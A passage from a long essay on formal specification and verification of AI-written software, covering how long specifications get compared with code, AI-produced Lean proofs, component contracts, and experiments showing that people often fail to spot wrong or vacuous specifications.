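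The proof shows that information can pass between partitions only where the configuration allows it, apart from leaks through precise timing. One partition can run a copy of Linux, even if nobody has read or trusts its code. Murray and colleagues first proved the property for the kernel's specification, then used the existing proof of correctness to extend it to the C code. They estimate that this reduced the work by about a factor of ten. The extension was possible because they had chosen a form of noninterference that refinement preserves.

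This protection restricts how people can use the system. Devices may not access memory directly. Programs that control devices must repeatedly check whether a device is ready, because the kernel can't pass on the device's signals without creating a leak. Partitions can't exchange the kernel's usual two-way messages, because these would let information flow back to the sender. The proof revealed no leak that required a change to the kernel's code, but it revealed several features that partitions must not share, some of them not obvious.

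A program can still leak information through timing. If it asks the kernel to do something just before its turn ends, the next partition starts slightly late, and that delay can carry a signal. Murray and colleagues think it's impossible to remove timing leaks completely on modern commodity hardware, so they recommend limiting how much information the leaks can carry.

Containment also can't stop a component from leaking secrets through the output it's supposed to produce. The directory's sorting function can reveal salaries through the order of the names without access to files or a network, because the company publishes the sorted list itself. A simpler precaution is to delete the salaries before sorting, so the function has no secret to reveal. This doesn't work for a component that needs the secret to do its job, such as a password checker.

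### Restricting the implementation

A team can also reduce unspecified behaviour by requiring a component to give the same result every time. *Verifying Determinism in Sequential Programs* describes a checker for Java that examines a program before it runs and either verifies that it is deterministic or gives a warning. The checker found 87 previously unknown errors in 90,097 lines of code, some of them in programs whose developers had already looked hard for this kind of mistake.

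Determinism makes behaviour easier to reproduce, but it doesn't guarantee secrecy. `sorted(staff)` is deterministic and reveals the order of the salaries every time. The result must depend only on public information to keep the salaries secret.

Keeping results fixed can also make software slower. Developers of the MongoDB database wanted to replace a stable sort with a faster unstable one, but found that another feature relied on the stable order to pick the first record in each group. In their example, the feature returned 30 instead of the correct 20. To use the faster sort, they would have had to change that feature or break what its documentation promised.

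When many users already rely on an unspecified order, the maintainers can promise to keep it. The maintainers of JUnit, a Java testing tool, did this after a new version of Java changed the order in which JUnit tests ran. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* recommends this if leaving the order open brings no benefit. Otherwise the promise may rule out better implementations later, as Parnas found with his indexing program.

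The alternative is to vary the order deliberately so that nobody can depend on it. Google's Java engineers randomised the order in which one common data structure lists its contents. They still had to report bugs to every team whose tests failed, but the next Java upgrade would not cause the same problem again. For `std::sort`, Google's engineers shuffled the input before each sort, but only in debugging mode, because shuffling could slow programs down considerably. The shuffle usually differs between runs, so a test that relies on the order of ties passes on some runs and fails on others, and its owners eventually see that it is broken. A program that never runs in debugging mode can still depend on the order of ties.

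Hardware designers restrict implementations too. Thompson explains that they normally divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts can affect each other and often use a clock to coordinate them. These rules let people understand each part separately and would have excluded the evolved circuit. The rules probably also make circuits larger. Thompson thought a human designer would have needed considerably more of the chip to do the same job, though a very clever one might have proved him wrong.

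Thompson preferred to keep the freedom and test more widely. The plan was to score each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that depended on one chip's peculiarities would score badly. Thompson acknowledged that this might not work, because nobody could test every combination of conditions.

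## Do specifications stay shorter and clearer than implementations as systems grow?

Each requirement added to a specification, such as a time limit or a rule about secrets, gives readers more to check. A large system may need so many requirements that its specification becomes as long and hard to follow as its code. Reading the specification instead would then save little work.

### Is a detailed specification just code?

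The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that a specification precise enough for an AI to reliably build a working program from it must turn into code or something very much like it.

The main example is Symphony, a program from OpenAI that hands out tasks to coding agents. OpenAI published Symphony's specification and invited people to have an agent build the program from it in any language. The document lists the fields of stored records one by one, and parts of it are pseudocode. It also gives a formula for how many milliseconds to wait before retrying a failed task:

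delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum)

Under OpenAI's specification, the program waits 10 seconds before the first retry, 20 before the second and 40 before the third, up to a default maximum of five minutes. A programmer would write nearly the same line in the code, but the whole specification is a sixth as long as the program OpenAI published with it.

Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a request to create an empty code repository.

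Wayne rejects the same slogan because a specification allows multiple programs, and the code is only one of them. Wayne adds that researchers were generating programs automatically from specifications before language models could do it. Those specifications were types for small functions, which were clearly different from the finished code.

Wayne's definition is right. Even Symphony's retry formula leaves open how the program counts attempts and where it stores them. But a specification could fit that definition by allowing a billion different programs and still run to thousands of pages.

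Gonzalez's failed build is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude may have departed from the specification. Gonzalez's YAML example has the same weakness. YAML is a format for settings files, and its specification is very detailed and comes with a set of tests, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully conform to it. Both cases show that implementers make mistakes and that their work should be checked, but they don't show that the specification is code.

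Gonzalez also quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who argued that mathematics advanced when mathematicians replaced ordinary language with formal symbols. His argument supports writing specifications in formal notation rather than prose.

Gonzalez's strongest evidence is the length of Symphony's specification, which is a sixth as long as the code. That is a saving, but not a large one. If a team writes eight times as much code as before, as Anthropic's engineers do, and reads only specifications a sixth as long, it has a third more to read than when it read all its code.

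Complaints about long specifications are much older than AI. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) wrote in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that specifications of algorithms are short and may stay the same for centuries, while those of real systems are immense, often about as long as the systems themselves, and liable to change daily. The payroll of the French national railway, for instance, needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill.

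De Millo and colleagues also wrongly predicted that no large program would ever pass a formal verification. Their main objection was that nobody would read the proofs, which no longer matters much now that a proof checker can do so. But a proof checker can't judge a specification for people, so their point about the length of specifications still needs an answer.

### How long specifications are in practice

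The gap is widest in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and it can be stated in a line or two of Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude proved it over 11 days in August 2026, writing 13 million lines of Lean that contain about 29,500 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. A separate tool confirmed that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of mathematics.

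Even a one-line specification can be wrong. Xena gives a version of the theorem that looks right but is false because it lets the numbers be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. But nobody could prove it, so anyone who tried would immediately find the mistake.

Other famous statements are much longer. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. Many of these definitions describe the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the regular families.

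*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed reviews of more than 600 programs and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate, though reviewers at this rate still caught only somewhat more than half of the defects in code. The table below uses 200 lines an hour to convert the lengths of the mathematics and of xv6, the small operating system that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified, into review time, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

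| Text | Lines | Time at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 or 2 | Under a minute |
| Definitions of what xv6's users may see | 1,591 | 8 hours |
| The same, plus memory, devices and starting disk | 4,627 | 23 hours |
| Crucial definitions for the simple groups | About 5,600 | 28 hours |
| The code of xv6 | 6,657 | 33 hours |
| New definitions for the Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 | Over 50 hours |
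| Everything in xv6's theorem, including the processor | 25,839 | 129 hours |
| Specifications of xv6's internal functions | 85,030 | 425 hours |
| Complete xv6 proof | 1.6 million | 4 working years |
| Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 32 working years |

The estimated hours for mathematics are probably too low, because a line that defines a sporadic group is harder to check than a line of ordinary code. Even so, one expert could read the classification's definitions in a few weeks, while reading Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem would take most of a career.

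The gap in length between specification and implementation is much smaller for software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) breaks down the 42,000 lines of CompCert, the verified C compiler. About 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the meaning of the languages it works with, and 32,000 are proof. The definitions are two-thirds as long as the compiler code. A reader of the final theorem could skip some of them, because they cover languages that CompCert uses only between its own steps.

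On length alone, the theorem about xv6 does worse than the code, because its definitions take 129 hours to read and the whole kernel takes 33. Most of that time goes to a 21,000-line description of the RISC-V processor, published by the organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard. Anyone who verifies another program for the same processor can reuse the description. Without it, the definitions take 23 hours, still not much less than the code.

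However, reading xv6's code doesn't give the same assurance. Students study and modify this teaching system, yet Kaashoek and Zeldovich still found 11 bugs in it, ten in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. Several depended on two processors acting at almost the same moment, which is easy to miss when reading code line by line.

Earlier research on AI provers used exercises with much shorter specifications than those of real systems. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) collected proof tasks from real systems written in Rust. These tasks had 498 lines of specification on average, compared with 8 to 25 in the older exercises. In one project the average was 2,037 lines, or ten hours of reading, because a single task often required a description of every state the whole system could be in.

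Prose specifications vary just as widely in length. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. Claude Code built the agent from it, and the new agent then built a working copy of itself from the same specification. According to Monperrus, an engineer can read and audit it in under five minutes. At the same pace, the 34,900-word specification of Attractor, a similar project by StrongDM, would take about three hours.

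The agent's specification can be so short partly because the agent passes each task to a language model, which the specification doesn't have to explain. Monperrus recommends keeping specifications under 1,500 words and leaves open whether the method works for very long ones. Monperrus suggests testing a specification by giving it to two engineers, or two models, and checking whether their programs behave alike. Another test is whether any sentence names a data structure, because such a sentence is probably too detailed. Symphony's specification would fail that test.

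Proofs grow faster than specifications. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that the length of a proof rises with the square of the length of the statement being proved. A specification ten times as long would then need a proof about a hundred times as long. Optimising an implementation can also lengthen its proof. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Its first version needed 45 lines of Lean for each line of C, and 75 after its developers added optimisations. Neither kind of growth adds to the reader's work, because nobody has to read the proof.

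### Why some specifications are short

A specification can be short when people can recognise a good result without knowing how to produce it. The main theorem about lean-zip, a verified compression library, fits on one line because it compares the decompressed output with the original file, which the user already has. A reader can judge that requirement without knowing how compression works.

Specifications are also easier to keep short and clear when people already share the concepts. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only whole numbers, addition and powers, which Mathlib defined long ago. Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups, so a statement of the classification of finite simple groups has to include their definitions. Once Mathlib has them, the statement could shrink to a few lines. The total amount of text would stay the same, but many people would have checked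 the definitions and used them for other things.

Shared definitions can still be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the official RISC-V description when they couldn't finish a proof. The description allowed one processor core to accidentally restore access to a piece of memory just after another core had removed that access. They reported the mistake, and the maintainers agreed it was an error. They also ran 77 tests to compare their model of the whole computer with an emulator and other RISC-V implementations, and found 35 differences, some harmless.

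Building such a shared stock for software would take a lot of work but is feasible. *It’s the Specification, Stupid!*, published in Communications of the ACM, proposes large specifications for processors, operating systems, databases and other common parts. It estimates that eight to ten of them would take 100 to 120 person-years, or about 12 each. That estimate may now be too high, because it dates from December 2025, before AI agents had verified whole systems such as xv6. But the article treats writing specifications as mostly a social process of getting people with different interests to agree, which AI may not speed up much.

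Special cases make specifications long, and there may be no shorter way to state them. If a payroll really has 3,000 rates, its specification has to list them or give rules that produce them. Small programs have exceptions too. xv6 includes `grep`, which prints the lines of a file that contain a given word. The original version silently stopped searching when it reached a line of 1,023 bytes or more. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made it continue to the next line, but they didn't want it to use unlimited memory, so it still never finds a match in a line that long. An accurate specification of `grep` has to mention this exception.

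The theorem about xv6's console grew in the same way. Besides the normal response to a command, it has to cover cases where memory runs out before the command starts, the power fails, or the user sends output to a file and reads it back after a restart. These cases help explain why the definitions of what users may see take 1,591 lines.

Sometimes nobody agrees on what the specification should be. The verification company Galois spent several years trying to write a formal specification for PDF. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* explains that PDF programs try to open as many files as possible, so each one repairs faulty files in its own way, and two programs may show the same file differently. Galois could not classify most files in a large collection of PDFs as clearly valid or clearly bad. Its finished specification did not match what existing programs did or settle what they should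 do.

Galois lists what useful specifications usually have in common. They use fairly simple mathematics, help people reason about the system, and describe a clear boundary between the system and everything else. The system's designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Web browsers and word processors don't have specifications like this, but compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating system kernels do, and those are the programs that people have verified most successfully.

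When Galois asks clients for a specification, it may get two slides or a 7,000-page requirements document. If it finds that the system does something else, the client may answer that the difference doesn't matter or that the requirement changed six months ago. Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify all the compilers and small operating-system cores and then get stuck. A team can still prove a narrower property of a browser, such as the absence of memory errors, but that covers much less than a complete specification would.

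### When an AI invents the concepts

Mathematicians understood the sporadic groups before anyone defined them in Lean, but an AI might state a result in terms that no person has ever used. De Millo and colleagues observed that mathematicians look for simple ideas, and that if some important concepts aren't simple, people will probably never discover them; an AI may not have the same limit.

New concepts do little harm to readers if they appear only inside a proof. Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 minor lemmas, but the final theorem is only about whole numbers and powers. Anthropic reports that agents usually checked each other's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. These checks saved effort, though the final theorem didn't depend on them.

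The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI found solutions to them that become infinite after a finite time. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes the written proof as mostly incomprehensible but says there is little doubt that the solution is correct, because it came with a Lean proof. People had long asked whether such solutions exist, so they could understand the answer without understanding the argument.

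A specification is harder to read when new concepts appear in the specification itself. In a formal language, a reader can always replace each new term with its definition until only familiar terms remain, but this can make the text enormous. Suppose an AI defines 30 new concepts, and each definition mentions the previous concept twice. Writing out the last one in full would take 2³⁰ copies of the starting idea, more than a billion. The reader has to learn the concepts instead.

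When a specification relies on many technical definitions, one can prove a consequence of it that uses only familiar terms. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did this for the xv6 operating system. Their most general theorem relies on 1,788 lines of definitions from a specialised logic that tracks which part of a program may use which piece of memory. Their theorem about the console describes only the characters that go in and out, so it uses none of those definitions.

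An engineer could treat an AI's invention similarly. Suppose an AI devises a new measure of stress and proves, from the usual equations of mechanics, that any bridge scoring below 1 will carry its planned load. Without having to understand the measure, the engineer could ask for a proof that one particular bridge will carry 40 tonnes. That statement is simpler but less general, since it covers only that bridge.

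This doesn't work if the new concept is the result, as in a classification, where the reader needs to know what the things on the list are. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, and says the best evidence for them is that the theorem has a proof. A definition that accidentally left out a group would probably make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove. But a definition that let in too much might make the theorem trivial, for example by counting every finite simple group as sporadic.

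People can learn difficult new concepts, but it may take years. De Millo and colleagues recall that when Paul Cohen introduced the technique of forcing in the 1960s, it was so unfamiliar that hardly anyone understood his proof. Other mathematicians then restated it in terms they knew and found new uses for it, and by 1979 graduate students studied it routinely. Avigad and colleagues similarly value formal mathematics mostly because it lets people use and improve concepts, and they worry that AI companies will produce huge libraries that nobody uses. Forcing took a decade or more to become familiar, and a company that has to approve an AI's design this month can't wait nearly that long.

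### Fitting components together

People can also keep a large specification manageable by dividing it among components. An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions are true. This extends Meyer's division between caller and component to components that keep running and affect each other.

Two components can remove duplicates together in this way:

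| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sorter | Any list of numbers | The same numbers in increasing order |
| Duplicate remover | Equal numbers stand next to each other | Every number from its input exactly once |

Each component needs a proof that it meets its contract. Someone also has to prove that the sorter's guarantee implies the remover's assumption, which is easy here because sorting puts equal numbers side by side. Together, these proofs show that the pair removes the duplicates from any list. A user needs to know only this result and can ignore both contracts in the table.

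Sometimes two components each rely on the other's guarantee. Suppose two programs exchange messages, and each guarantees to send only valid messages as long as it has received only valid ones. At the start neither has received anything, so their first messages must be valid, and so must the replies, and so on. The circular reasoning is sound in this case. But if each program guarantees only that it will send a message after it receives one, the same reasoning can't show that any message will be sent, because both programs can keep that guarantee forever by sending nothing.

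In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura claims that if every component comes with a proof against a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". He contrasts this with testing, where two components can each pass their tests and still fail together. A programmer discussing the article on the forum Lobsters objected that one of the most common ways for verified code to fail is for two components to satisfy their own specifications but together break a requirement on the whole system. Another reader replied that De Moura's "shared specification" might mean a single specification for everything.

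The salaries in the staff directory show how the objection can be right. Suppose one component publishes the total salary of the Sales team, and another publishes the total for everyone who has worked there for more than a year. Both obey a rule against publishing any one person's salary. But if Ann is the only newcomer and the totals are 160,000 and 108,000, anyone can subtract one from the other and learn that she earns 52,000. Proving more about each component separately wouldn't uncover this leak, because the requirement is about what they publish together.

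Checking how parts of the kernel worked together exposed a bug in xv6. Two parts could send characters to the console, one for user programs and one for the kernel's own messages. Each checked whether the outgoing buffer was full and, if it wasn't, added a character. If only one space was left, both could find the space and add a character, overflowing the buffer. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had proved each part correct, but each proof assumed sole control of the buffer. The two parts couldn't both have sole control, so the proof of the whole system failed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed the bug by making both parts use the same lock.

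De Moura's claim therefore holds only if someone also states what the whole system must do and proves that the components' contracts fit together and imply it. This extra step was small in xv6, where the files that link the function proofs, start the system and assemble the final theorem come to about 29,000 lines, or 2% of what the agents wrote.

This is also evidence against De Millo and colleagues, who in 1979 saw no reason to believe that a large verification could be the sum of many small ones, or that a proof would survive even a one-line change to the program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. An agent typically needed 35 minutes per update. The slowest took 12 hours, partly because a new check in the code also changed a specification. But xv6 is small and fairly tidy, while De Millo and colleagues were writing mostly about billing and ticketing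 systems full of patches and exceptions.

### Reading only the outermost interface

If a machine checks how the parts of a system fit together, people may not have to read the contracts between them. For xv6, the proposal to read specifications instead of code depends on this, because the specifications of its internal functions are nearly 13 times as long as the code. Those specifications are only steps towards the final theorem, so readers of the theorem can skip them.

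The people who directed the work could ignore a surprising amount of detail. After finishing the proof in Rocq, they had an agent translate all of it into Lean, which halved its length. When one of them switched the project to the Lean version, the other noticed little besides faster checking, because their discussions with the agents were rarely about the details of either language.

Someone who reads only the outermost theorem has to notice what it doesn't cover. The xv6 theorem covers a handful of commands. If a user overwrites the command shell's file, the theorem guarantees only that the kernel keeps its own records in order, not what appears on the console. It also allows any output after the user runs an unverified program in xv6's sandbox, until someone turns the machine off and on again.

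The outermost interface also depends on who is using the system. A person typing commands needs the theorem about the console. A programmer writing a new application for xv6 needs the specification of each system call, which the person typing commands would consider internal. The more varied a component's users are, the more of its internal specifications somebody has to read.

Reading the inner contracts can also expose mistakes that no proof would. xv6 lets a program stop another by passing the other program's number to `kill`. If the number was 0, the function marked an empty slot in the list of programs, so whichever program later took that slot would stop as soon as it started. This broke none of the rules that the kernel's proof relied on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it because an accurate specification of `kill` looked strange, and they changed the function to do nothing when the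 number is 0.

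## How well do people spot a specification that is wrong?

Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the fault in `kill` because its specification looked strange to them, but by then they knew xv6 well. Someone reviewing a specification that an AI has just written has less knowledge of the system to draw on. A mistake in the specification can also do more harm than one in the code, because the AI may then prove that its program makes the same mistake.

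Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" rather than coding errors. Robyn Lutz reached a similar conclusion in the early 1990s from software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The dangerous errors arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because engineers had misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

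Makers of spacecraft and aircraft test their code heavily, which removes many coding errors before they can hurt anyone. Faulty requirements probably cause a smaller share of the failures in ordinary software, but that share will rise if proofs remove the coding errors there too.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what must happen always, eventually or within a certain time. Engineers use it to specify how robots should behave, and many describe it as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim and found that none had tested it on people.

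They therefore ran a test with 62 participants, mostly members of the public, plus some specialists from research groups. Each participant saw a small grid map and a specification for the moves of a blue team in a game of capture the flag. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. The participant then chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan it permits wins the game.
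- It is invalid, because it permits a plan that loses.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.

Each participant had a short lesson with practice questions, then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols and appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees.

Suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and never touch a red player. Blue can satisfy it by taking the flag and walking home, but also by standing on the flag for the rest of the game. A reader who pictures only the first plan will call the specification valid. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

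On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 judgements right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have given 33%. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 15 correct judgements, but would have found no faults. This comparison may slightly understate how well participants did, since those who rightly rejected a specification but chose the wrong reason probably got no credit.

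Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that let blue lose. They preferred the English versions to the formulas and trees, but judged them no more accurately. Longer specifications weren't significantly harder to judge, though all of the specifications were short compared with those for real systems.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 who counted as familiar were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

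The experiment has limits. It tested one logic, which most participants had only just learned. Participants had no experience of the system they were judging, and a wrong answer cost them 67 cents. A computer could also have done the task for them, because "blue always wins" is easy to state formally. Hurley and colleagues, who used a similar game, argue that this makes the results more worrying, because a robot's owner may want something much harder to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

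Their follow-up tested whether practice with examples helps. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". One group had to draw paths on the map before answering, either three winning paths to call a specification valid or one losing path to call it invalid. A second group did the same while a program checked that each path obeyed the specification. A third group answered without drawing paths.

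The three groups scored 66%, 67% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison included only 45 people, and anyone in the second group who gave up and guessed got no credit, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The exercise also had a weakness, because three winning paths don't rule out a losing one.

### Readers who know the notation

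Reviewers of real specifications would usually have more training than this. Siu and colleagues describe two earlier groups of experiments with Z, a specification language based on set theory. In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, such as treating a case as relevant to a rule because both mentioned the same things. They also reasoned less strictly when a specification described real objects, as most useful specifications do. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training.

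Students on a specification course did better in a study by Bollin and a co-author. They were right about symbols 89% of the time, about logical implications 79% of the time and about incomplete operations 63% of the time. Recognising symbols is the easiest of these tasks and the least useful for finding mistakes.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the logic used in the capture-the-flag game. Two of them had attended a research talk whose introduction to linear temporal logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They then tested students taking a logic course and researchers who had used the logic before. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

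| Participants | Explaining a formula in English | Writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas was much easier than writing them, which favours having an AI write the formula and a person read it. But even the researchers misread about one formula in seven, and these formulas were only a few symbols long.

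Many mistakes came from reading a formula as if it were ordinary English. Suppose a train's specification contains the formula "door open implies engine off". Without the word "always", this applies only to the first moment, though it looks like a rule for the whole journey. A train that starts with its door closed could later open it at full speed and still satisfy the formula. Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake when participants wrote formulas, and some of them also read formulas as if a missing "always" were there.

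Students had similar trouble with "until". In this logic, "the light is red until it is green" requires the light to turn green eventually. About half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 thought a light that stayed red forever would satisfy the statement.

### Short specifications that look right

A specification can be wrong even if it takes only a line or two. An example is the version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Xena that forgets about 0:

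```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

One incorrect Lean specification of Fermat's Last Theorem states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It fails to exclude 0, which is an easy mistake to make because many textbooks start the natural numbers at 1, while Lean starts them at 0. According to Xena, any mathematician who knows Lean would see the mistake.

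Experts did miss a fault in another short specification. Lahiri describes a contract that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It made two promises, which could be written in Python like this:

```python
assert set(result) <= set(a) & set(b)
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

The first promise is that everything in the result is in both lists, `a` and `b`, and the second is that the result has no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled this contract "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy both promises. An automatic test found the gap. The fix is to also require that every item that is in both lists be in the result, which in the Python version means replacing `<=` with `==` in the first promise.

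The Fermat statement is too strong, so no proof of it can succeed. The contract for common elements omits a requirement, which makes the proof easier than it should be. A failed proof can therefore expose an impossible requirement, but finding a missing one depends on a reader or a separate test.

### Programmers judging AI-written contracts

The closest test of the proposal so far, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), used contracts like these. Its participants were 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. The postconditions came from an earlier paper by one of its co-authors, Madeline Endres. That paper had suggested that programmers could check AI-written postconditions against their own intent.

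Each programmer saw ten functions, each with a description, working code and one postcondition, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. A postcondition counted as correct if it never rejected a right answer. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

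The largest difference came from another function for finding common elements, which had to return them sorted and without repeats. One of its postconditions was:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result, and `l1` and `l2` are the two lists. For [1,1,2] and [1,4], the right answer is [1]. But the assertion goes through the first list, finds 1 twice and compares [1] with [1,1], so it rejects the right answer. The only result it accepts for these lists is the empty list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion judged it incorrect.

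The correct postcondition for the same function required the result to be sorted, to have no repeats, and to contain only items found in both lists. Of the programmers who saw it, 92% approved it. It never rejects a right answer, but it also accepts the empty list, like the contract Lahiri describes.

The programmers also rated how completely each postcondition described the function. Their ratings of correct postconditions rose with the number of bugs those postconditions could catch, with a correlation of 0.18. Kaufman and Murali conclude that the programmers had an intuitive sense of completeness, but the correlation is too weak to rely on for finding a vacuous specification.

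Programmers who read a correct English comment beside the postcondition took longer but were no more accurate than those who had no comment. When the comment left out one of the postcondition's requirements, programmers were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% without a comment, and they felt more confident. An AI's summary of a contract is therefore a poor substitute for checking the contract itself.

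GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the postconditions, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but that would not make reviewers better at finding the mistakes that remain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 postconditions are wrong. At the rates in this study, reviewers would catch about 25 of them and also reject about 250 good ones. Only one rejection in 11 would be correct, and reviewers might start to ignore their own doubts.

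Errors may be even harder to spot in larger specifications, but there is little evidence about this. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes that engineers review only specifications and none of the verified code. Hickey also plans to test whether one notation is easier to read than another. The test will include a question that the specification doesn't answer and a specification with one deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory instead of from the specification.

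### Judging examples

People may find it easier to judge a single result than a general rule. Few programmers would accept that [1,2] and [2,3] have nothing in common, even if they had just approved a contract that allows this answer.

Kaufman and Murali saw something similar when they asked ten more programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where a programmer rejected a postcondition, the programmer had worked through an example that broke it. Most did so only after they suspected a problem. When programmers relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

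A system called TiCoder finds useful examples for the user. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how it works:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that comes closest to splitting the programs in half.
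4. The user says whether the test shows the right behaviour, the wrong behaviour or an input the function need not handle.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the user and asks about another test.

To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many programs pass it and how many fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. If four programs pass and four fail, the score is 1. If seven pass and one fails, it is 1/7. A test that every program passes scores 0, because the user's answer wouldn't eliminate any of them. If every split is even, three questions are enough to choose among eight programs.

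Given the request "remove the duplicates from a list", TiCoder might show the user a test in which [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,3,4], for the user to accept or reject. A user who wants to keep one copy of each number rejects it, and TiCoder discards every program that removes all copies of a repeated number. The user doesn't have to notice that the request was ambiguous or read any code.

Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The developers also reported less mental effort with TiCoder. Fakhoury and colleagues then simulated a user who always answers correctly. Within five questions, the share of tasks where the model's first program was right rose by an average of about 46 percentage points.

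This is the most encouraging result for human judgement, but it comes from a small study of short functions, and the developers judged programs instead of specifications. TiCoder's questions can cover only differences between its candidate programs. If every candidate relies on the list having no negative numbers, for example, no question will reveal this. Fakhoury and colleagues also expect the method to work less well when a test needs a complicated set-up that the user can't easily check.

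The examples in Hurley's experiment barely helped, perhaps because people had to invent them. Finding an example that exposes a fault takes much of the same insight as finding the fault. In TiCoder the computer finds the example, and the person only has to say whether the result is right.

Researchers are trying the same approach with temporal logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that infers a formula while the user only labels sequences of events and answers questions in ordinary language. Its developers have not yet tested it with people. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool that let people with no training in logic ask formal questions about how an AI agent drives among other cars. Most understood the answers, but some mixed up "behind" and "in front of", and others ignored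 the constraints they didn't understand.

### Trying a running version

People often find out what they want only by using something, but all these experiments assume that they already know. In *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that teams very rarely know all their requirements at the start and that they discover many of them from users. Brooker therefore recommends revising the specification repeatedly and having AI update the code to match.

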